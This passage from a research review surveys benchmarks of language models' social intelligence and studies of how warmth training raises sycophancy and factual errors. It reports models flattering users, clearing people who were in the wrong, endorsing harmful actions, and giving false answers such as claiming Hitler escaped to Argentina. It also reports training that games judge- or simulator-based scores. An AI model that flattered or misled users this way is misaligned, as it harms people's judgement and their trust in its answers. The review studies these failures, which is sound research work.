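In SOTOPIA's usual setup, a separate model plays each character and has a private goal. It is simpler to have one model write the whole conversation, knowing both characters' goals. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared the two setups using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Goal scores were much higher when one model wrote both sides. In bargaining scenes, 94% of these conversations ended in a sale, compared with 30% when the models were separate. In another task, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. The single model usually had one of them name the right person almost at once, which a real stranger could do only by luck.

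Zhou, Su and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on the single-writer conversations and tested it again with private goals. The share of bargaining conversations that ended in a sale rose to 93%, and goal scores for bargaining also rose. They attribute this to an overly agreeable style the model had picked up, not to better negotiation.

If they are right, agreeableness can raise a SOTOPIA score as well as lower it. Giselle loses by accepting $620, but a player who walks away with no phone may lose more. A high average goal score is therefore weak evidence of bargaining skill unless the researchers also report the terms of the deals. The party task is harder to pass by agreeing, because the characters have to find out a fact, and the training barely helped there. In one conversation, the trained model guessed "Chris" and then "Demetrius". The single writer had also guessed at names, but the trained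 model lacked the knowledge that had made those guesses work.

### Kindness and lost goals in SocialEval

SocialEval separates reaching a goal from using the abilities that lead to it. Its 153 branching stories average about nine plot lines each, of which only 1.4 end with the protagonist achieving the goal. In one story, three bullies corner a schoolboy, Ming Qin, and demand his money. If he threatens to call a teacher, they beat him. If he hands over the money and begs, he gets away for the moment and can then go to his teacher, ask his father to move house, or gather friends for revenge.

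A separate question tests persuasion by asking what he should say to escape safely. In one wrong answer, he tells the bullies that they could earn money honestly. This is the most high-minded of the four options, but it probably wouldn't help him escape.

The table shows how often, in per cent, people and DeepSeek-R1, the model with the best overall result, reached the goal. Prosocial stories involve cooperating, negotiating or helping, while antisocial ones involve manipulation or open conflict.

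| Stories | People, Chinese | DeepSeek-R1, Chinese | People, English | DeepSeek-R1, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 64.9 | 54.3 | 59.9 | 52.8 |
| Competitive | 55.0 | 32.2 | 40.0 | 30.8 |
| Antisocial | 51.3 | 28.0 | 50.0 | 26.4 |
| All | 61.8 | 47.1 | 55.2 | 45.7 |

The gap was much smaller on the separate ability questions. In Chinese, people averaged 80.2% and DeepSeek-R1 77.6%. Some of the difference between the two gaps arises because a story requires several good choices in a row. If it required five, those accuracies would give success rates of 33% and 28%. The gap would grow from 2.6 points to five, still well short of the 14.7 points that Zhou and colleagues found.

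A preference for kind behaviour could explain part of the rest, since DeepSeek-R1 trailed people most in the antisocial stories. The researchers took stories in which people succeeded and models failed, and compared their choices at the forks where they differed. GPT-4o chose a positive line 59% of the time, compared with 38% for people. But DeepSeek-R1 chose one 39% of the time, about as often as people, so too much kindness can't be the main reason for its failures unless it was kind at the wrong moments.

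Safety training may also make models avoid playing a manipulator, even if they understand how manipulation works. The comparison with people is rough because it rests on 20 graduate students and 14 sampled stories, and only 20 of the 153 stories are antisocial.

### Replies that changed someone's mind

PerSo uses a real outcome as its answer key, whereas SOTOPIA relies on a judge and SocialEval relies on its screenwriters' idea of what would happen next. PerSo's conversations come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion for others to challenge. A poster whose view changes awards a mark called a delta to the commenter who changed it.

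Each of the 200 threads contains a post and two replies, one that earned a delta and one that did not. The model rates how persuasive each reply is, and the reply it rates higher counts as its choice. It also reads the post with one reply at a time and predicts what the poster will believe, feel and intend, choosing from four options. In one thread, the model has to predict that the poster will accept an argument about medical progress but keep a broader worry about well-being.

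The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. Random guessing would score 50% on choosing the reply and 25% on the other questions.

| | Successful reply | Belief | Emotion | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-397B, without reasoning | 76.0 | 80.5 | 41.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 83.0 | 59.0 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.0 | 79.5 | 37.3 | 77.8 |
| Gemma-27B | 71.0 | 60.0 | 25.8 | 64.5 |
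| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.0 | 73.8 | 36.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.0 | 80.0 | 39.8 | 75.0 |
| Three people, average | 60.0 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 72.5 |

Models that read the poster better also tended to pick the successful reply more often. Across all 15 published results, the average of the three reading scores correlates with the choice score at about 0.6. Because there are so few results, and three of them are repeat tests of the same Qwen models with reasoning switched on, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.85.

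There are clear exceptions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro read posters better than DeepSeek-V3.2 did but was worse at choosing the reply. Gemma-27B matched Gemini 2.5 Pro at choosing the reply, although it was far behind on beliefs and close to chance on emotions. *PerSo* compares only overall scores. It would be more informative to check whether a model that correctly predicts a particular poster's reaction is also more likely to pick the reply that persuaded that poster.

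A model can also pick the successful reply without considering the poster, because successful replies were 56% longer on average. A rule that always chose the longer reply would score 65.5%, more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the researchers removed the 33 threads with the most extreme length differences in favour of the successful reply, Qwen's score fell from 76.0% to 71.3%. The best models probably use more than length, but their advantage over this rule is modest.

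Using a real outcome avoids one problem with SESI, where the correct answer depends on which advice a crowd likes. The crowd still has some influence, because the dataset includes only threads where the successful reply also had more upvotes. A delta records one person's decision on one day, and a reply without a delta may have shifted the poster's view a little. The threads are public and date from January 2024 to October 2025, so newer models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. The comparison with people is also weak, because it uses only three computer science students, who judged 20 pairs of replies each and scored 40%, 65% and 75%.

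### Persuading without understanding the listener

Testing whether a persuader uses an understanding of the listener requires a listener who can't be persuaded any other way. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) built such a listener for a game called MindGames. They define planning theory of mind as the ability to work out how to change someone's beliefs or wishes so that the person acts differently, which goes further than the applied theory of mind that SimpleToM tests.

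In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows everything about the proposals, while the target lacks four facts. The target is a scripted program that chooses whichever proposal best fits its values and the facts it has, so charm has no effect on it. It answers questions honestly but never volunteers information.

Suppose the target dislikes fast AI development and wants more public trust. It currently prefers proposal C, and the persuader wants it to choose A. The persuader can win by revealing that A slows development and C speeds it up. But if the persuader adds that B slows development and raises public trust, the target will choose B. A persuader that tells the target everything, which might seem most helpful, therefore loses the game.

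When the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games and people won 22%. When this information was hidden, people won 29%, and o1-preview did significantly worse than people and not reliably better than chance. People asked about everything the target knew and valued in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. The models could plan well when told what the target knew and valued, but they often failed to ask for this information when they needed it. Friendliness can't explain this failure, because asking would have been polite.

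In a follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that o3, a later OpenAI model, also did no better than chance against the program when the program's knowledge and values were hidden. But when the targets were people, o3 outperformed human persuaders, whether the targets played assigned roles or acted on their own views.

Persuasion can therefore succeed without the persuader understanding the listener. A fluent argument or a well-chosen fact can convince many different people, even if the persuader doesn't know why it worked on any one of them. This also limits what a high score on *PerSo*'s choice task can show.

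However, the experiments don't prove that o3 ignored its listeners. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when it had information about the target. People, unlike the program, may also volunteer what they care about, so o3 could have used that information even if it was poor at eliciting it.

### Speaking to an angry boss

Self-presentation often depends on unstated social position. Tian, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Place*, tested whether models adjust to it. They started with 500 neutral questions in Chinese and had a model rewrite each one in eight voices that differed in power, emotional intensity and knowledge. One voice is an angry boss, who in the paper's example asks about the biological clock, calls it garbage and demands only the main point. The model begins with a textbook definition. When the researchers tell it to be submissive and concise,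 it says only that the clock is a sleep timer in the brain.

Six models answered all 4,000 messages, first without instructions and then with instructions describing the speaker and how to respond. Gemini 3 Pro rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply suited the speaker. Instructions raised the scores for replies to the angry boss by 1.8 to 3.1 points, depending on the model. Without instructions, the models tended to give powerful speakers long, soothing answers in the style of customer service.

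This is close to superficial friendliness, but the models weren't always too warm. In another example, someone fears that their heart is stopping, and the model responds with a calm, clinical explanation of the biological clock. The common fault is that the models don't adapt their manner to the person, so it may be too soft for one and too cold for another.

Tian and colleagues conclude that models have the necessary social knowledge but don't use it unless prompted. The results support this only in part, because the instructions told the models what tone to adopt as well as who was speaking. A model can follow an instruction to be brief without understanding anything about bosses. A fairer test would describe the speaker and leave the model to work out the tone.

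The researchers also report that models fail most with powerful speakers, but the scores for individual voices don't consistently show this. Averaged over the six models, instructions changed scores by 2.5 points for the angry boss and 2.3 for a desperate engineer, but only 0.5 for an angry director.

People may also disagree about what a good reply is. When a stranger writes like a boss, some would prefer a polite, complete answer to a submissive one, because the stranger is not the chatbot's boss. In the heart example, the reply that the paper presents as an improvement tells the person that they won't die and that it is only anxiety. This is warmer, but the model cannot verify that it is true.

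## What changes when a model is trained to be warmer

The SESI study changed models' manner with a short prompt, and the disagreeable versions scored slightly higher than the agreeable ones. Retraining changes a model's manner more thoroughly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original version. They tested the models on facts, so their results don't directly show what happens to social scores, but they do show whether a friendlier manner also changes what a model says.

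### Retraining on warmer replies

Ibrahim and colleagues define a warm reply as one that leads the user to infer good intentions, friendliness and sociability. They started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, spread evenly over six types, such as factual questions, creative writing and requests for advice. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound like a close and supportive friend while keeping every fact. They then fine-tuned five models from 2024 on these conversations, training them further to imitate the new replies: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, and Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

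To measure warmth, they used GPT-2, a small and much older language model, to estimate how likely a reply would be after two kinds of opening. In simplified form:

warmth = log P(reply | "My friend said") − log P(reply | "The stranger said")

The full measure also uses other relationships, such as mentor (warm) and examiner (cold). Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer. Warmth rose quickly during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with the version trained for two passes.

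### More errors on factual questions

The models then answered, in their own words, 500 trivia questions, 500 questions that invite common misconceptions, 500 medical questions, and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and similar claims. After warmth training, error rates rose by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 8.4 on misconceptions, 8.6 on medicine, and 5.4 on conspiracy theories. The average increase, adjusted for differences between models and tasks, was 7.43 points.

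In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, an original model and its warm version were asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version invited the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history together" and said many people believe he did escape.

The researchers also added a personal remark to each question. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

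These figures are percentage points, not relative changes. GPT-4o's error rate on plain questions rose from 8.2% to 12.2%, which is an increase of about 4 points, or about 50% more errors.

The study's abstract gives a much larger range, 10 to 30 points, which describes the worse cases, not the average. An earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), lists the results for each model. The table shows how many points higher the warm version's error rate was.

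| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a false belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

The gap was 10 points or more in about a third of the 90 combinations of model and condition, mostly with Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. Sadness widened the gap for three models but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

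The 11-point figure for false beliefs averages over all the personal remarks, which is why it is higher than the 8.6 in the table. It also includes errors that warm models would have made even if the user had stated no false belief. The 2025 version estimates the gap at 7.6 points without a stated belief and 11.0 with one, so only about 3.4 points come from the warm models' greater tendency to go along with the user.

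### Four checks on the cause

Retraining can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks, starting with general ability. On MMLU, an academic exam, four of the five models stayed within about two points of their original scores, but Llama-8B lost 8.6 points. All five stayed within three points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

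The second check was for reply length. Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, with a difference of 0.32 points per 100 characters. The 143-character difference therefore explains less than half a point. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found a gap of 6.99 points.

For the third check, they trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, depending on the model and condition. This is good evidence that the conversations themselves did not cause the loss of accuracy. But the cold replies were also more direct and concise, which may help accuracy, so cold training is not a neutral comparison.

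The researchers also gave the original models written instructions to be warm, instead of retraining them. The effect was smaller and less consistent than with retraining. In the 2025 results, Qwen-32B lost between 2 and 12 points, but Llama-70B was more accurate with the instructions in 15 of 18 conditions.

### Knowledge the models still had

After warmth training, Llama-8B got 29.5% of the plain questions wrong, almost the same as before. When the user mentioned feeling low, it got 41.9% wrong, compared with 28.9% for the original model. The user's mood doesn't change the facts, so the warm model must have been able to answer many of the questions it got wrong for a sad user. This resembles the earlier explanation that a model understands but pleases anyway. It also shows that a model's manner can affect what it asserts while its academic scores stay level. MMLU is unlikely to reveal such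 a change because picking from a list of options leaves a model little room to be comforting.

However, pleasing the user can't explain all of the errors, because warm models also did worse on plain trivia, where the user had expressed no feeling or opinion.

The experiment also doesn't fully separate warmth from agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to make its rewrites informal and say "we", but also to validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance. A model that learns to validate feelings may also validate beliefs, so a friendly tone without the validation might have done less harm. The study also didn't test whether the warm or original models could work out what people in a story thought or wanted. The closest it comes to a social test is a brief mention of early evidence that warm models affirm users too readily when giving personal advice.

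### Whether retraining alone causes the loss

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the study lacked an important comparison with models trained on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. They made this comparison using three models with 8 billion parameters and 15,870 conversations from the same collection. A third version of the training data matched the tone to the topic: direct for facts, firm for correcting mistakes, professional for medicine and refusals, and warm for emotional matters. The table shows how many points the models lost on average on three of the tasks Ibrahim and colleagues used.

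| Task | Replies left unchanged | Warm replies | Tone fitted to the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 7.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Trivia | 7.0 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Medicine | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 5.8 |

Training on unchanged replies reduced accuracy as much as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the drop came mainly from the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short test questions.

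This shows that retraining alone can produce losses of this size in small models, but not that it did so in the original study. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and their training did more damage to general ability. One model's mathematics score fell from 82% to 55% after training on unchanged replies, whereas mathematics scores hardly changed in the original study. Damage this large could hide a smaller effect of warmth. They also used multiple-choice versions of two of the three tasks in the table. And if the mismatch were the whole explanation, the cold models in the original study should have got worse too, unless their direct style made up for it.

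Shi and colleagues then trained the models on 4,803 examples that were closer to the test material. This time, warm replies lowered scores by at most three points on any of the three tasks. Adding an emotional remark to trivia questions lowered Llama's score by five points after warm training and by four without it, so the training had made Llama only slightly more sensitive to emotion.

Warm training lowered scores on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives otherwise, for example when a user demands an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. The three models' honesty scores fell from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. When the training replies had a tone fitted to the topic instead, the scores were 42%, 51% and 62%. The warm models' factual accuracy was about the same as before, but their answers under pressure matched those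 facts less often. Warmth may not be the only reason for these differences, because the fitted replies included direct practice in correcting people, and no model was trained on unchanged replies from this second set. In the first set, the models trained on warm replies scored higher on MASK than those trained on unchanged ones.

### Warmth without agreement

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, a 2026 study, tested 13 mostly small language models playing assigned characters. Nine of the models deferred to users more when their character was more agreeable. The other four did not, and in one of those the relationship between agreeableness and deference was moderately negative.

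*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) separately scores whether a model agrees with a user's false claim and whether it ignores the user's feelings. For example, a user might insist that the earth is flat and say that friends have just humiliated them for believing it. A good reply would correct the claim and acknowledge that the humiliation hurt. In each test conversation, another model plays a user who presses the point over five messages, and a model judge scores the replies for both failures.

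Pulipaka and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to the user or flattered them in 64.4% of the conversations that tested for sycophancy, but failed to acknowledge feelings properly in only 5.5% of those that tested for that. When the model was instructed to put accuracy first, the first rate fell to 7.4% and the second rose to 41.8%. The same instruction made all eight models tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, less sycophantic but worse at acknowledging feelings. Another prompt asked for firmness about facts and proportionate warmth. With it, Gemini's sycophancy rate was 24.9%, and it almost never failed to acknowledge feelings properly. The three other models tested with this prompt improved in a similar way.

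With explicit instructions on how to do it, these models could therefore be kind without agreeing. But the researchers wrote the prompt to match their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

Training may achieve something similar. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, also from 2026, reports that four small models trained on a low-agreeableness personality became less likely to comply with harmful requests, while their replies stayed as warm or became warmer. Ordinary training on empathetic conversations often made the models more likely to comply. The study concerns safety, and it is not yet known whether the same method would protect factual accuracy or social judgement.

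### Social scores before and after training

The most informative experiment would be to run a set of social-intelligence tests on the same model before and after warmth training. No one seems to have published this experiment, but several studies are similar.

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate their models' answers to mental-health questions for empathy from 1 to 5. The table shows the results of the first round of training.

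| Model | Original | Replies left unchanged | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 |
| Qwen | 3.95 | 3.04 | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.49 |

The two kinds of training used the same conversations, which were not about counselling, and differed mainly in how the replies were phrased. The models trained on warm replies scored about one point higher on empathy, which is strong evidence that a model judge can give a higher empathy score for manner alone. Rewarding manner may be partly fair in counselling, but the score would be misleading as a measure of how well a model understands the person asking.

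Other researchers have trained models to give better emotional support, which involves more than tone. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, compared several such methods on a small Qwen model. (They are not the team that studied emotional support in 49 models.) SentientBench scores a conversation by how a simulated user feels at the end, while EQ-Bench 3 covers a wider range of emotional skills. These are the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge:

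| Training method | SentientBench | EQ-Bench 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 42.5 |
| Kardia-R1 | 25.5 | 28.8 |
| RLVER | 46.5 | 44.2 |
| CARE, added to RLVER | 91.4 | 55.9 |

*RLVER* (2025) rewards a model for the simulated user's final mood, which is almost exactly what SentientBench measures. This training raised the model's SentientBench score by 37 points, but its EQ-Bench 3 score rose by less than the normal variation between runs. Kardia-R1 also made the simulated user happier, but it lowered the EQ-Bench 3 score. A model can therefore get much better at making a simulated user feel good without a similar gain in broader emotional skill.

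CARE, the researchers' own method, changes what it rewards from turn to turn. It might reward reassurance early in a conversation and practical help later. It raised both scores, which suggests that fitting the reply to that point in the conversation matters more than general soothing. But CARE also uses a model judge during training, so it may partly teach the model to write replies that judges score highly. Its gain on EQ-Bench 3 was smaller with GPT-5.5 as the judge, at 5.6 points instead of 13.4.

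*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) comes closest to changing only a model's manner and measuring the effect on a social-intelligence test. The study made a model more agreeable by adjusting its internal activity and gave it SocialEval's ability questions. The model did better at abilities such as managing anger and slightly worse at acting on its own behalf. The effect of agreeableness on a total score therefore depends on the mix of questions. This may help explain why agreeable prompts lowered scores on SESI but tended to raise theory-of-mind scores in *PHAnToM* (2024).

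A full version of the experiment would compare three copies of a model, trained on warm, cold and unchanged replies. The formula from the opening section shows what to look for:

change in score = *a* × change in understanding + *b* × change in friendliness

If the training changes only friendliness, the change in score shows how much the test rewards it. As the opening section explained, the test would need some questions where kindness is wrong, and separate questions about what is going on and what to do. The main possible results would mean different things:

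| After warmth training | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Scores rise where kindness is right and fall where it is wrong, on both kinds of question | The model follows a friendly pattern, and its total depends on the mix of questions |
| The model still reads situations correctly, but its advice becomes too soft | It understands but pleases anyway |
| Scores fall everywhere, including where kindness is right | The training damaged the model, which the copy trained on unchanged replies should confirm |
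| Scores stay the same | The test doesn't depend on manner, so a high score is better evidence of understanding |

The last result would be convincing only if it also held for free replies, since multiple-choice scores might stay level for the same reason that MMLU scores did. The test would also need to be fairly large. If training changed whether a model answered correctly on 20% of SESI's 500 questions, the standard error of the change in its score would be about √(0.2 / 500) ≈ 2 points. The personality prompts changed SESI scores by only 3 to 6 points, so an effect of that size could easily be missed. With 2,000 questions, the standard error would be about one point.

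## Taking the user's side in personal conflicts

The studies of warmth training mostly tested models on factual questions. Personal conflicts test social judgement more directly, because the user is one of the parties and usually hopes to hear that the other was at fault. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the best-known test of social sycophancy in these conflicts. A study in *Science* with the same lead author reported how flattering replies affect the people who receive them.

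### Face, and four ways to protect it

*ELEPHANT* starts from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the self-image that a person wants to keep up in front of others. A speaker can protect someone's face by affirming it or by avoiding anything that would challenge it. Cheng and colleagues measure four ways in which a model might do this:

- Validation: the reply affirms the user's feelings or point of view, for example by calling them understandable.
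- Indirectness: the reply offers things to consider instead of clear guidance.
- Framing: the reply accepts the user's description of the problem. If someone asks how to handle their insecurity about dating a widower who adored his late wife, it gives tips on insecurity and never asks whether there is anything to be insecure about.
- Moral sycophancy: the reply takes the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

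For the first three measures, GPT-4o reads each reply and marks the behaviour as present or absent. The score compares models with people:

score = share of model replies showing the behaviour − share of human replies showing it

The researchers tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on 3,027 requests for general advice. They also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided against the poster in all 2,000. The most popular comment served as the human reply. The table shows the percentage of replies with each behaviour.

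| | People, general advice | Models, general advice | People, poster in the wrong | Models, poster in the wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 22 | 72 | 7 | 57 |
| Indirectness | 21 | 84 | 8 | 65 |
| Accepting the framing | 60 | 88 | 47 | 81 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash validated posters who were in the wrong about as rarely as people did, and it challenged the posters' framing more often. The other ten models were well above the human rates on all three measures.

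Style probably explains some of the difference, since popular forum comments tend to be blunt and a model can be gentler without misjudging the conflict.

### The same conflict told from both sides

Moral sycophancy is harder to attribute to style, because the model has to give a verdict. Cheng and colleagues took posts in which the forum had judged the poster not to be in the wrong, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to turn off location sharing with his jealous girlfriend. In the flipped version, the girlfriend asks whether she was wrong to want it on. The model sees each version separately and can answer only that the teller is or is not in the wrong. If one of them really was at fault, a model that clears both has contradicted itself.

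The models cleared both tellers in 48% of the 1,591 pairs on average. The table shows all the possible outcomes, in per cent.

| Model | Cleared both | Cleared only the wronged person | Blamed both | Cleared only the wrongdoer | No clear verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15 | 27 | 4 | 3 | 51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 41 | 27 | 16 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 73 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 56 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
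| Mistral 7B | 49 | 6 | 7 | 36 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 56 | 8 | 6 | 28 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 65 | 21 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67 | 20 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 67 | 11 | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68 | 5 | 2 | 16 | 10 |

The first column is misleading on its own because Claude failed to give a usable verdict on at least one version in half of the pairs. It looks as consistent as Gemini there, but when it judged both versions, it cleared both tellers in 15 of 49 pairs (about 31%). Gemini's low rate came partly from blaming both tellers. GPT-5 did best because it usually told the two sides apart.

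Most of the other models hardly did. On average, the models agreed with the forum about both tellers in 24% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from tossing a coin for each verdict. A model that answered "not in the wrong" 70% of the time, regardless of the story, would clear both tellers in 0.7² = 49% of pairs, close to the average in the study. Qwen cleared the wrongdoer every time. For these models, a fixed tendency toward lenient verdicts explains the results as well as a tendency to please the particular user.

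The test has weaknesses of its own. Cheng and colleagues assume that people would back only one side, but they did not have people judge the flipped stories. GPT-4o's retellings also change the question being judged. In one pair, somebody asks whether it was wrong not to give a niece money for her graduation, and the niece asks whether she is wrong to feel disappointed. A sensible person could say that neither was wrong, since the niece can be disappointed without being owed anything. The published instructions also had GPT-4o turn "Am I in the wrong?" into a question about whether the other person was in the wrong. A model that then said both times that the same person was not in the wrong would be consistent, but would be scored as sycophantic. In the published examples, the narrators ask about themselves, so this probably affected few pairs.

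### Newer models, and the same models in an app

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) repeated the flipped-story test in spring 2026 with 1,000 of the pairs. It tested each model through its API, the connection that developers and most researchers use, and through the website that ordinary users see. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the models cleared both tellers of blame, next to the earlier result for a model from the same company.

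| Model | Earlier model | API, 2026 | Website, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 11 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 22 | 38 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 22 | 20 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65 | 82 | 43 |

Tests through the API show little sign of general progress. The newer Claude model's 22% is an improvement on the older model's 31% on the pairs it answered. Claude appears to have declined only because the older model often gave no verdict, while the newer one nearly always did.

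Three of the four models did worse on their websites than through the API. On its website, ChatGPT was more than twice as likely to tell both sides of a conflict that they were not at fault, and it accepted the framing of posters who were in the wrong in 93% of replies, compared with 63% through the API. A company may add hidden instructions to its website or route messages differently, but Klem and Peters could not tell which difference mattered. DeepSeek did better on its website. Klem and Peters suggest that the website may reflect the value Chinese culture places on harmony, but the same company runs both versions, so culture alone can't explain the difference.

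### What flattering advice does to people

The *Science* study *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first counted how often the same 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One poster asked whether they had been wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply, as The Decoder describes it, explained that the lack of bins was deliberate and that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered "No" and discussed the poster's intention.

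The study's best-known finding is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. On requests for general advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%. On posts like the one about the rubbish, models endorsed the poster 51% of the time. The human rate there was 0% because the researchers picked only posts that the forum had condemned. Models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions that included forging a supervisor's signature.

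For general advice and harmful actions, these rates leave out replies that took no clear position. For general advice, the typical model clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action in only 885 of 3,027 replies. When models did take a position, they usually sided with the user.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 American participants in total then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or critical model over eight rounds of live chat. The table shows how much higher or lower the flattered group's ratings were than the criticised group's, on scales from 1 to 7.

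| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Repair meant apologising, taking a first step, or changing one's own behaviour. In letters to the other person, 75% of the participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may partly explain the difference.

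The experiments had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more apologetic. The effect was smallest in the live chat, the most realistic setting.

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the flattering model more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Participants who were told that an AI had written the reply thought less of it than those who were told a person had, but it influenced them just as much.

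In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Tone did not significantly affect how right participants felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. Both depended on whether the reply endorsed their conduct, so making a chatbot sound colder would probably not remove the harm.

### From what people like to how models behave

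Preference training could turn this liking for flattery into a model's habit. *ELEPHANT* examined pairs of preferred and rejected replies from datasets that developers use for such training. In pairs about personal advice, 38% of the preferred replies were validating, compared with 33% of the rejected ones, and 58% of the preferred replies were indirect, compared with 54% of the rejected ones. The two groups showed no clear difference in how often they accepted the user's framing.

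These gaps are small, but training can magnify them. Suppose that whether one reply in a pair validates the user is unrelated to whether the other does. When only one of them does, it wins this often:

(0.38 × 0.67) / (0.38 × 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.62) ≈ 55%

Although a person choosing between such replies would pick the validating one just over half the time, training a model to write the reply with the highest predicted score would push it toward validating almost every time, other things being equal.

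Validating replies may also differ in other ways, such as being more careful or more complete. The pattern also varies between datasets. In HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset, preferred replies were more indirect than rejected ones in the half about avoiding harm and less indirect in the half about being helpful. In the helpful half, though, 79% of preferred replies accepted the user's framing, compared with 60% of rejected ones.

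In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs in which the preferred reply validated the user only where people had done so. On posts by people in the wrong, the model's validation rate fell from 58 points above the human rate to 3 points below it. Preference training can therefore remove excess validation in a small model, which makes it more plausible that such training also creates it. To prove that, researchers would need to train copies of one model on ordinary preference data, with and without the flattering replies.

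Some of the bias may come from earlier training on ordinary text. People on the Reddit forum are more likely to side with a poster who mentions a boyfriend or husband than with one who mentions a girlfriend or wife. Several models show the same tendency, which they could have learned from Reddit.

### Whose verdict counts, and whether tact is a fault

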